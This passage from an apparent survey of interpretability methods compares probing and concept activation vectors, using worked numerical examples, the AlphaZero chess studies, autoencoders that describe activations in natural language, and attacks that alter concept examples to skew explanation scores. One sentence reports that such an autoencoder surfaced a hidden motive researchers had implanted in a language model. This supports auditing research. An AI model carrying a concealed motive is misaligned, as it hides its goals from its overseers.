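All these tests rely on a classifier with a fixed list of labels, as do many recent tests on larger models. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies TCAV to a classifier that works on the activations of a large language model, with features of educational videos as concepts. The classifier's logit serves as the class score, and the TCAV score is the share of positive predictions that are more sensitive to the concept than to a random one. Such a test explains the added classifier but reveals little about the text that the language model would write.

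The class score can be any number that the model computes smoothly from its activations. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses the grade that an automatic examiner gives to a language learner, and its concepts include the speaker's gender and first language. Wenkmann and Garreau tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and used the similarity between a zebra photograph and the words "a photo of a zebra" as the class score. They also computed CAVs and TCAV scores for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small language model, on film reviews. Their aim was to measure how much the method's results vary between runs.

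For a model that writes freely, the closest thing to a class is the next token. At each position the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and use the difference between the two answers:

S(x) = ∇(z_yes − z_no) · v

The difference is safer than the logit of "yes" alone, because a step that raises all logits equally leaves every probability unchanged. The inputs X_k are then the prompts to which the model answers "yes". For the restaurant reviews, one could ask a language model for a star rating and compare the logits of "1" and "5". The result depends on the question's wording and on which tokens count as the answer, so a careful study would try several versions.

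The researcher also has to decide at which tokens to take the step. Nejadgholi and colleagues took it only at the token that represents the whole text. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) calculates a sensitivity for each token, weights it by the classification token's attention to that token, and combines the results into one score per input. This method also indicates which words the sensitivity comes from, but it still requires a class logit.

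No single logit captures a property of a longer answer, such as its tone. Researchers can instead take a finite step at every token by adding a CAV to the activations as the model writes, and then examine the text. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) describes this method, called steering, as a widespread use of CAVs in large language models. For instance, *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the activations of texts with and without a concept such as toxicity, then shifts the activations along the classifier's normal vector during generation to control what the model writes. To turn steering into a test, a researcher would have to state in advance how the text should change and compare the CAV's effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

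## What probing and TCAV share and where they differ

The first three steps of a TCAV test, up to training the classifier, amount to a small probing study. The methods differ only after that, when probing measures the classifier's accuracy and TCAV measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes in the activations along the classifier's direction.

| | Probing | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | From one layer of a frozen model | The same |
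| Labelled data | Usually an annotated corpus with thousands of examples | Often a few dozen examples of the concept, and a negative set |
| Permitted classifiers | Any, linear or not | Only those that yield a single direction |
| Result | Accuracy on held-out examples | Share of a class's inputs whose score rises along the direction |
| Typical controls | Random labels, untrained networks | CAVs from random examples, repeated training |
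| Claim | The property is decodable | The output responds to the direction |

### One classifier, two results

According to Lee and colleagues' survey, the main difference is that a CAV comes from a binary classifier for one concept, while a probe has several classes, often linguistic ones. This describes common practice, but it matters little mathematically, because subtracting a linear probe's verb weights from its noun weights gives the normal vector of the boundary between nouns and verbs. A researcher could step along that vector much as along a relative CAV.

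Kim and colleagues ran a probing study when they plotted the accuracy of their CAV classifiers at each layer to estimate where a network learns each concept. They treat the result as a lower bound, presumably because a better classifier might find the concept in an earlier layer. They also report TCAV scores by layer, which instead measure how a concept affects the network's predictions. Stripes already affected the zebra score in earlier layers, while the effect of a race concept on the class "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output.

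Probing and TCAV studies can use the same terms for different kinds of evidence. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), Konz, Godfrey and colleagues call the normal vector of a linear probe a CAV, but they use the probe's accuracy to judge whether an image network has learned a concept. Accuracy rose with depth for snakes and was highest in the middle layers for a visual pattern in which fine detail gives way to coarse. The validation set for that pattern had only 20 pictures, so one picture changes the accuracy by five points. These accuracies don't show whether any class score responds to the concept. Readers who see the term CAV should therefore check whether the researchers also measured the concept's effect on the output.

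TCAV needs a linear classifier because it requires one direction that is valid for every input. In the earlier subject-verb agreement example, an MLP probe succeeds, but no single direction leads towards agreement, because the subject's entry has to go up when the verb is plural and down when the verb is singular. A researcher who can decode a property only with an MLP can still report a probing result, but has no CAV to use in TCAV.

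The controls also guard against different errors: those for probing guard against memorisation by the probe, and those for TCAV guard against meaningless directions. Passing one check doesn't imply passing the other. A highly selective probe can find a direction that has no effect on the model's output, and a direction to which the output is highly sensitive can come from a classifier that is barely more accurate than chance.

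### Three cases with two numbers

Suppose an activation has only two entries, a₁ and a₂. Across inputs, each has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The original model computes its class score as 3 × a₂, so the score's gradient is (0, 3) for every input. Half of the researcher's examples show the concept. The concept's presence shifts the average activation in one direction, and its absence shifts it equally far in the opposite direction.

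| Case | Shift in a₁ | Shift in a₂ | Probe accuracy | Ideal CAV | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±1 | 0 | 84% | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 or 1 at random |
| B | 0 | ±0.1 | 54% | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| C | ±1 | ±0.75 | 89% | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1 |

The best boundary lies halfway between the two groups. If the shift has length d, an example falls on the correct side with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This gives an accuracy of 0.84 for d = 1 and 0.54 for d = 0.1. In case C, d is √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, so the accuracy is 0.89.

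In case A, the probe works well, but the output does not depend on the property it detects. An ideal CAV would have a sensitivity of zero. Real CAVs are estimated from limited samples, so they tilt slightly, for instance to (0.995, 0.1) or (0.995, −0.1). The first gives every input a sensitivity of 0.3 and therefore a TCAV score of 1, while the second gives −0.3 and a score of 0. If the researcher draws new examples for each run, the scores average 0.5 and the t-test correctly shows no significant effect.

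But this requires new concept examples as well as new negative ones, and Kim and colleagues describe replacing only the negative set. If the fixed concept examples happen to have a slightly high average a₂, most of the 500 CAVs will tilt the same way. When both sets have the same size, the share of CAVs that tilt upwards is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The t-test then gives a significant result unless this share is within about 0.05 of one half, so it would give a false positive about nine times out of ten. This may partly explain why Pfau and colleagues got so many false positives from the original test.

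In case B, the probe is almost useless, but the CAV points along the one entry that matters. The TCAV score is 1 if the researcher has enough data to find that direction. When the CAV is the difference between the two groups' averages, it has the right sign only 78% of the time with 30 examples of each kind, and 99% of the time with 270 of each.

A TCAV score of 1 doesn't mean the concept matters much, either. Examples with and without the concept differ by 0.2 in a₂ on average, which changes the class score by 0.6, whereas noise alone makes the class score vary with a standard deviation of 3. The sensitivity of 3 is the change in class score for a step of length 1, which is five times the average difference between the two groups.

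Case C is the most misleading because both methods seem to succeed. It is a numerical version of the restaurant chain's problem, in which a₁ records whether a review mentions a long wait and a₂ records how angry it sounds. The probe is even more accurate than in case A because anger is further evidence of a wait, and a step along the probe's direction raises the one-star score for every review. But adding a mention of a wait to a review without making it sound angrier would not change its score.

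More data can't correct this, because (0.8, 0.6) is already the best direction for separating the two groups. A negative set of equally angry reviews by customers who had not waited could correct it, because the difference in a₂ would disappear and case C would turn into case A. But the analyst has to suspect the role of anger before choosing such a set. Researchers have measured such mixtures of correlated features in real networks, and interventions on the activations offer another way to separate them.

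If only a linear layer separates the activations from the logit, the gradient is the same for every input, so the TCAV score for any one CAV is either 0 or 1. A reported score of 0.8 from such a layer can only be an average over several CAVs, 80% of which had a positive sensitivity. Kim and colleagues, however, regard scores from layers near the output as a sign of more direct influence on the prediction.

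### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

One large study took the idea of concept vectors from TCAV and most of its procedure from probing. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself. Two of the researchers, Been Kim and Martin Wattenberg, had helped develop TCAV. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, which a search procedure uses to choose a move. The study examined the network without the search.

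McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to any chess position, rather than as a collection of examples. Many such functions already existed in Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation adds up hand-written scores for things like king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote 116 more, including one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. Because a computer can label any number of positions with these functions, they could train most probes on 100,000 positions from human games.

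Each layer has 16,384 activation entries, so they penalised large weights in a way that sets most of them to zero. Many concepts have a numerical value, and for these they measured success with the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c is the concept's true value at a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if it always predicts the average.

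They repeated this for every layer and many stages of training, and plotted the results for each concept as a grid. The grid's first layer is the raw board and its first training stage is a network with random weights, and both serve as baselines. Probes for random labels, a third baseline, scored zero everywhere.

For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, it rose steeply over the first layers and levelled off by about the tenth of twenty layers. Stockfish's total score reached an r² above 0.75. Whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move became easier to decode all the way through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. Accuracy for other concepts, including Stockfish's score for threats, peaked in early layers and then fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either discard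 this information after using it or encode it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A longer first version of the study, also titled *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), explains how the penalty on weights can distort such results. Suppose the network marks a queen that the player can capture by activating an entry for the queen's square. A probe limited to a few entries will rely on the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest, even though the network encodes all of them. A CAV from such a probe would likewise point along only some of the entries that encode the concept.

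A probe's imperfect r² can reflect a real difference between the network and the human definition of a concept. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction favoured White too much, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search follows an exchange of pieces to its end, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network must account for it. These positions came from the first combination of concept, layer and training stage the researchers tried, so they had not selected it for its neat result.

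To relate concepts to the network's output, McGrath and colleagues used neither a gradient nor the probes' directions. They tried to predict the network's estimate of the game's result, v, from the values of several concepts at once:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

The list c contains the concept values for a position, w holds one weight per concept, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Material, meaning the value of the pieces on the board, was among the first concepts to get a clear weight, after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility got clear weights only after 8,000 steps. Their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps on, when probes could also decode these concepts much better. In a separate regression on piece counts, after 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces came close to those in chess textbooks.

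This regression has one advantage over a test with a single CAV. In case C, it could include both waiting and anger and give all the weight to anger. But it can adjust only for concepts on the list, and it shows which concepts correlate with the output, not which ones the network uses to compute it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their methods establish correlation, not causation. In the longer version, they add that testing on new positions cannot rule out a confounder, because a feature that accompanies the concept in the training positions will usually accompany it in the test positions too. Editing the position doesn't isolate a concept either. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

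AlphaZero's play provides some independent support. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games from different training stages before he saw the other results. He judged that the network had only a crude understanding of material after 16,000 steps and a solid one after 32,000. The later version won all 100 games against the earlier one. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the most progress in king safety. Material came before king safety in the regression too, although this doesn't show that the directions found by the probes produced the better moves.

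### Concepts that nobody named

A probe or a CAV can find only concepts that the analyst has thought of and can label. In AlphaZero, most of the concepts tested become no easier to decode after the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute features that were not tested. Probing for additional human concepts might never reveal those features.

Unsupervised methods search the activations for structure without using concept labels. Lee and colleagues describe an early method for image networks by Ghorbani and co-workers. It cuts pictures of one class into segments, groups similar segments and treats each group as a concept for TCAV. The analyst no longer has to collect examples but still has to decide what each group shows.

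McGrath and colleagues tried a more general method, non-negative matrix factorisation, on AlphaZero. At each layer, the network has 256 numbers for each square of the board. The method approximates them as a sum of 36 fixed patterns, each multiplied by a weight that cannot be negative. Plotting a pattern's weights on the board can reveal its meaning. One pattern in the third layer seems to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. However, most patterns in later layers remain unexplained, and the named concepts were also least useful for those layers.

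In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues replaced the human labels with the output of AlphaZero's search, which ranks some lines of play above others. For each concept, they looked for a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the activations is higher along a preferred line than along inferior ones. Like a CAV, this vector linearly separates two sets of activations, but the analyst doesn't have to say what distinguishes them.

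Schut and colleagues kept a resulting vector only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from positions that exemplify it, which eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those vectors did not fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games. They tested some of the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, who at first solved 13 of 52 puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, the grandmasters solved 24 of 51 new ones.

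This result is encouraging for a method that starts without named concepts, but it comes from only four players. They may also have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The concepts still have no proper names, and the researchers could describe one only as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". A probing study starts with a clear definition and may miss what the network computes, whereas here the researchers have a vector that seems useful but struggle to say what it means.

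For language models, a common unsupervised tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A person or another model then has to interpret each direction, usually from the texts that activate it most. In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic presented a method that produces descriptions directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

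L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The share of variance explained is 1 − L/V, where V is the variance of the activations, and it works like r² in the chess study. According to Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, at first the texts were not insightful and the reconstructions were far off, but both improved over training. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. A probe for "the user's first language is Russian" could probably have detected the same thing, but nobody would have had a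 reason to train one.

The method is much less precise than a linear probe. Its texts often contain false details, such as quotations that don't occur in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found broad themes more reliable than specifics, and gave more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. The verbalizer is itself a large language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, whereas a linear probe can do little more than compute a weighted sum. It also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the main part of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

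The method also depends on human choices. The verbalizer produced nonsense when training began from a plain copy of the language model. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries of texts that another Claude model had written, which may have influenced the kind of thing it mentions. On one classification test, the later unsupervised training raised the score for Opus 4.6 only from 83% to 86%. The choice of layer also matters. In a model that they had given a hidden motive, the motive appeared in texts from a layer just before the middle but not in texts from a layer two-thirds of the way through.

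Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations also favours whatever varies most in them, which may not be what the output depends on. In case B of the two-number example, the concept accounts for 0.01 of a total variance of 2.01, or about 0.5%. An autoencoder could leave the concept out and reconstruct the activations almost as well, even though the class score responds more strongly to the concept's direction than to any other. A researcher who thought to name the concept could still find it with a few hundred examples.

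## Checking what the learned direction stands for

A CAV is named after the labels in its training data, but it can reflect any feature that helps separate the labeled sets. If a researcher trains a classifier on pictures with and without cars, the normal vector is called "the car direction", and both the probe's accuracy and the TCAV score seem to be about cars. Most pictures of cars also show a road, however, so a road detector would also separate the two sets well. Case C of the two-number example had the same problem, since anger was mixed into a direction that was supposed to stand for waiting.

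### Classifiers that never saw the concept

*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested how well a classifier can detect a concept without having seen any examples of it. The tests used the image network ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings.

1. Train an ordinary linear classifier on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without the concept, and collect 50 that it wrongly assigns to the concept.
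3. Train another classifier to separate these 50 mistakes from the 50 original pictures without the concept.
4. Test both classifiers on the same new pictures, half of which show the concept.

For example, the horse classifier from step 3 was trained without any pictures of horses, using only pictures that the ordinary classifier had mislabeled as horses. Averaged over all concepts, the classifiers from step 3 were still right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers. The two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The directions for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

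High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a direction stands for its label. It is harder to tell from this experiment how much of the ordinary direction stands for other things, because the procedure itself produces some of the similarity between the two directions. All 50 mistakes score high along the ordinary direction, so a classifier trained on them tends to recover that direction, whatever it stands for. The two classifiers also share their negative examples.

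In a more direct test in the same paper, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random pictures that did not contain the concept. The accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, where guessing gives 50%. For classifiers trained to mark where the object is in the picture, it fell only from 63.3% to 59.0%. Pasted pictures look unnatural, which may explain part of the drop, and no method got much above 60% on them. But the difference between the two kinds of classifier suggests that the ordinary ones relied heavily on the surroundings. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the classifiers support this. For "building", classifiers often relied on the upper corners of the picture, probably because visible sky suggests an outdoor scene.

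The training data did little to prevent this. Each activation had far more entries than the number of training pictures, and a linear classifier could separate the 100 pictures perfectly for each of the 148 concepts. Many directions therefore fit the data equally well, including some that depend mostly on roads or sky.

The directions still carried some information about their concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also calculated TCAV scores for the concept "dog" and all 1,000 classes of the network. A small step along the dog direction raised the probability of dog breeds about 70% of the time, and that of most other classes about half the time. The direction seems to be a mixture of dogs and other things, and a TCAV score cannot show which part of the mixture affects the output.

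### Why a probe uses features it does not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on other features even when the concept itself is easy to read from the activations. They assume that the concept has its own entries in the activation, and that these entries alone are enough to classify every training example correctly. The other entries need to agree with the label only for the examples closest to the boundary. Under these conditions, a classifier that maximises the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, still gives the other entries some weight.

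An example with four restaurant reviews shows why. Two numbers describe each review. The first measures how clearly the review mentions a long wait, and is negative if it doesn't mention one. The second measures how angry the review sounds.

| Review | Activation | Distance from boundary, first number only | Distance from boundary, both numbers equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief mention of a wait, angry | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
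| Long description of a wait, calm | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| Probably no wait, calm | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Certainly no wait, angry | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |

Both classifiers label all four reviews correctly. Anger is unrelated to waiting here, since each group has one angry review and one calm one. But the two unclear cases lie further from the boundary when the classifier also uses anger, so the classifier with the largest margin gives both numbers the same weight.

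Support vector machines, a common choice for CAVs, are designed to produce large margins. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution if the data are perfectly separable and training runs long enough. The object classifiers were trained under these conditions. However, the theorem shows only that the weight on other features isn't zero, and that weight may be small in practice. Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on text without the theorem's assumptions. They mostly tested methods that use a probe's direction to erase a concept, and errors in the direction made the erasure inaccurate too.

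### The weights that separate and the direction of difference

Even if two groups differ only in the concept, the best classifier may learn a direction other than the concept's. Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights to show where in the brain something happens. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut in the wrong place. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large as the first's, although the second sensor doesn't record the brain signal.

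Their two-dimensional example can also be read as a case of two-number activations. The examples with the concept have the average (1.5, 0) and those without it (−1.5, 0), so the groups differ only in the first number. Within each group, the two numbers vary with the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The first number thus has a variance of 1.02 and the second 0.15, and the negative covariance means that the second tends to be low when the first happens to be high. The weights of the best linear classifier are

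w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = Σ⁻¹(3, 0) ∝ (1, 2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the two groups. The second number gets twice the weight of the first even though its average is the same in both groups. It helps because a low second number suggests that the first is too high by chance, and the weighted sum corrects for this. This raises accuracy from 93% with the first number alone to 99%.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the direction in which the groups differ a pattern. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of all the data, Σ_x, gives the pattern:

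a ∝ Σ_x w

In the example, the distance between the groups adds 2.25 to the variance of the first number, raising it to 3.27. The pattern is then (3.27 − 2 × 0.30, −0.30 + 2 × 0.15) = (2.67, 0), which correctly points along the first number.

The filter is the right choice for only decoding the concept, but it can lead to a false conclusion in a TCAV test. Suppose the class score depends only on the second number, with gradient (0, 1). The CAV from the classifier is (1, 2) divided by its length, or about (0.45, 0.89), so the sensitivity is 0.89 for every input and the TCAV score is 1. But the concept's presence does not change the second number, so it cannot affect the class score. A step along the pattern gives the correct sensitivity of zero.

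### Mean-difference CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, therefore propose using the pattern as the CAV. With a concept that is either present or absent, it is simply the difference between the two average activations:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

This resembles the plain averages in the studies of abusive language, except that it subtracts what the examples share with other inputs.

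To test which kind of CAV is more accurate, Pahde and colleagues created pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. They inserted time stamps into photographs of skin, brightened X-rays of hands and swapped single body parts of computer-generated birds. The difference between the two pictures' activations gives the true direction for that pair. In the image network VGG16, mean-difference CAVs had a higher average cosine similarity to these true directions than classifier CAVs did, at all 13 convolutional layers and in all three datasets. As expected, the classifiers were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. Rescaling the activation entries to similar ranges, which researchers often skip, made the classifier CAVs more accurate, but still less accurate than the mean-difference CAVs.

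Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to test TCAV scores. Each of ten species had one defining part, such as its wings, and all other parts were random, so an accurate network had to use the defining part. They measured how far the score for that part was from 0.5. Mean-difference CAVs reached the maximum distance in all three networks, while classifier CAVs fell short in two of them. This test is less convincing than the comparison with picture pairs because its measure ignores the direction of the effect. A score of 0, which would mean that the right wings count against the species, rates as highly as a score of 1.

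They also fine-tuned networks to ignore the time stamps by penalising sensitivity along the CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a standard attribution method assigned to the time stamp fell from 62% to 26% with the mean-difference CAV, but only to 54% with the best classifier CAV. In the other two networks, neither kind of CAV changed this share much.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that one common classifier can produce either kind of CAV. Ridge regression predicts the labels +1 and −1 from the activations and penalises large weights with a strength λ. Its solution is

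w = (XXᵀ/n + λI)⁻¹ Xy/√n

Here X contains the activations of the n examples, y contains their labels, and I is the identity matrix. If λ is very large, the matrix in brackets is almost λI, so multiplying by its inverse rescales Xy but barely changes its direction. Xy is the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the others. If both groups have the same number of examples, Xy has the same direction as the difference between their means.

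In the example from neuroscience, the ridge weights are proportional to (0.15 + λ, 0.30).

| Strength of the penalty λ | Direction of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 99% |
| 1 | (1, 0.26) | 95% |
| 10 | (1, 0.03) | 93% |

A researcher who chooses the ridge penalty by validation accuracy would get the direction furthest from the mean difference. This is sensible for a probe but not for a CAV, and papers that use ridge regression for CAVs should at least report the penalty.

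Mean-difference CAVs don't solve the problem of separating cars from roads. In the test with replaced backgrounds, their accuracy was 53.5%, slightly lower than that of ordinary classifiers. Their directions for different concepts were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.09 for the classifiers. Averaging cancels out features that vary independently of the concept, but it keeps every feature whose average differs between the groups. If 99 of 100 pictures of cars show a road, the one exception hardly changes the average, while a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that picture. Consistent with this, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers kept improving with more training pictures and mean-difference CAVs did not. They recommend the mean difference when examples are scarce and a classifier when there are plenty.

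The two studies are therefore consistent. Pahde and colleagues inserted artificial concepts, which probably co-occurred with few other features, so noise was the main source of error. In photographs of everyday objects, co-occurring features matter more. In case C, where the noise in the two numbers is independent, both methods give the same mixed direction.

### Different layers

The choice of layer also affects what a direction stands for. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether CAVs for the same concept at two layers can be equivalent. If they were, adding v₁ to the earlier activation would have the same effect as adding v₂ to the later one. For every activation a of the earlier layer, and with f as the computation between the layers, this means that

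f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues proved that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a part that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form. In ResNet-50, they could not make two directions for stripes equivalent even when they optimised v₂ for that purpose. They suspect that CAVs at different layers represent different components of a concept.

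A concept's TCAV scores can therefore contradict each other across layers. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on *Elements*, a dataset they made of artificial images containing shapes of different colours and textures. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The shape classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy gave no reason to trust one layer over the other. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to matter for the tiger and leopard classes near the end of the network but not earlier.

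To see how common such disagreement is, they counted how many layers gave a score above that of random directions. If p is the share of layers that did, the consistency is

|2(p − 0.5)|

A score of 1 means that all layers agree, and 0 means that they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for *Elements* and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet-50. But 23% of the scores for *Elements* and 14% of those for ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Researchers who test only one layer cannot tell whether their result is one of these cases.

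### Entangled concepts and negative sets

The original model's training data can merge two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks on different versions of the same dataset of artificial pictures. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When every red shape was a triangle, but triangles could have other colours, their similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and no other shapes were, the two CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

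Even the slight similarity affected the TCAV scores. The class "striped triangles" does not depend on colour, yet "red" scored high for it in the network trained on data in which every red shape was a triangle. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. However, the network could have used red as additional evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake, so its accuracy does not show that it ignored colour. Testing this would require changing the colour information and observing the class score.

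CAVs for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarity. The direction for red therefore also stands for "not blue" and "not green", so a step along it changes more than the amount of red.

In their medical case, Nicolson and colleagues found that the accuracy of the concept classifiers depended on the choice of negative examples. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and defined each concept with 70 pictures. Some concepts were signs that doctors look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels, and others were possible distractions, such as a ruler in the picture. Classifiers for the medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures of skin, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the sign.

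With both negative sets, the TCAV scores were consistent across layers for many medical signs, and irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But with the expert-labelled negatives, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar CAVs. The CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity to all the others. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared negative set. Pictures with regular or irregular vessels differ from pictures without vessels mainly in that they show vessels, so both CAVs may stand for visible vessels. A relative CAV that compares regular with irregular vessels would suit the medical question better.

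Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical scores is meaningful, because the classifiers trained with random negatives performed poorly and those trained with labelled negatives learned the wrong concepts. The classifiers for rulers were accurate, but the influence of rulers on melanoma appeared positive in one layer and negative in another. A researcher who checked only whether the scores were significant and medically plausible would have concluded that the network reasons much like a doctor.

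CAVs can also encode where a concept appears. The CAV for dark borders responded mostly to the top of the picture, and randomly flipping the examples made the classifier more accurate. The same can happen with text if, for example, every concept example mentions the wait in its last sentence.

### Attacks on the examples

If a TCAV score depends so much on the concept examples, someone who controls those examples can control the score. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed each pixel of the concept pictures by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They chose the changes to move the pictures' activations as close as possible to the average activation of either unrelated pictures or another concept's pictures.

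When Brown and Kvinge moved pictures of stripes towards unrelated pictures, stripes no longer seemed important for the class "zebra". When they moved pictures of corgis towards a honeycomb texture, corgis appeared to matter for the class "honeycomb". They measured importance by the average sensitivity rather than by the share of sensitivities that were positive. The strength of the effect varied between concepts, classes and layers.

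The usual significance test doesn't protect against an attacker who alters the concept examples, because it only draws new random negatives. Brown and Kvinge repeated each test with 70 different negative sets, and the false results persisted. The attacker also doesn't need access to the network under study. Stripe pictures altered to mislead one network also made stripes look unimportant in two others with very different architectures. Researchers who download concept examples from a public source should therefore compare the results with those from examples they collected themselves.

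Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues focus more on the negative set, which researchers often choose rather arbitrarily. They show that the CAV's average direction and variability depend on the distribution of the negative examples. Their attack manipulates the CAV to shift the sensitivities of several classes towards signs chosen in advance. It works directly on the activations, so it illustrates the worst case and does not show how easily someone could get the same result with real pictures.

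### Predicting activations from features

A classifier or mean difference that uses one label at a time cannot separate the concept from features that tend to occur with it, unless the researcher chooses examples that separate them. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of probing in *Beyond Decodability*. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from several labelled features at once.

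If the only feature is whether the concept is present, a regression that predicts the activations from it gives exactly the mean-difference direction. With several features, the regression estimates the effect of each one while holding the others constant. In the restaurant example, it could attribute the shift in the second number to anger and only the shift in the first number to waiting. This requires enough angry reviews with no wait or calm reviews with one.

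Shen and colleagues used ridge regression and measured the share of the variation in the activations that the features do not explain:

UV = 1 − r²

Here r² is the measure from the chess study, applied to the predicted activations. Shen and colleagues first fitted the regression with all features, then removed one group of features and refitted it. If UV rises from 0.60 to 0.63 without grammatical features and to 0.70 without lexical ones, the grammatical features contribute 0.03 and the lexical features 0.10 that the remaining features cannot replace. When two groups contain the same information, removing either one alone changes UV little, so they also removed groups together.

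These contributions share a scale, unlike the accuracies of ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These accuracies do not show that the speaker has more influence on the activations, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

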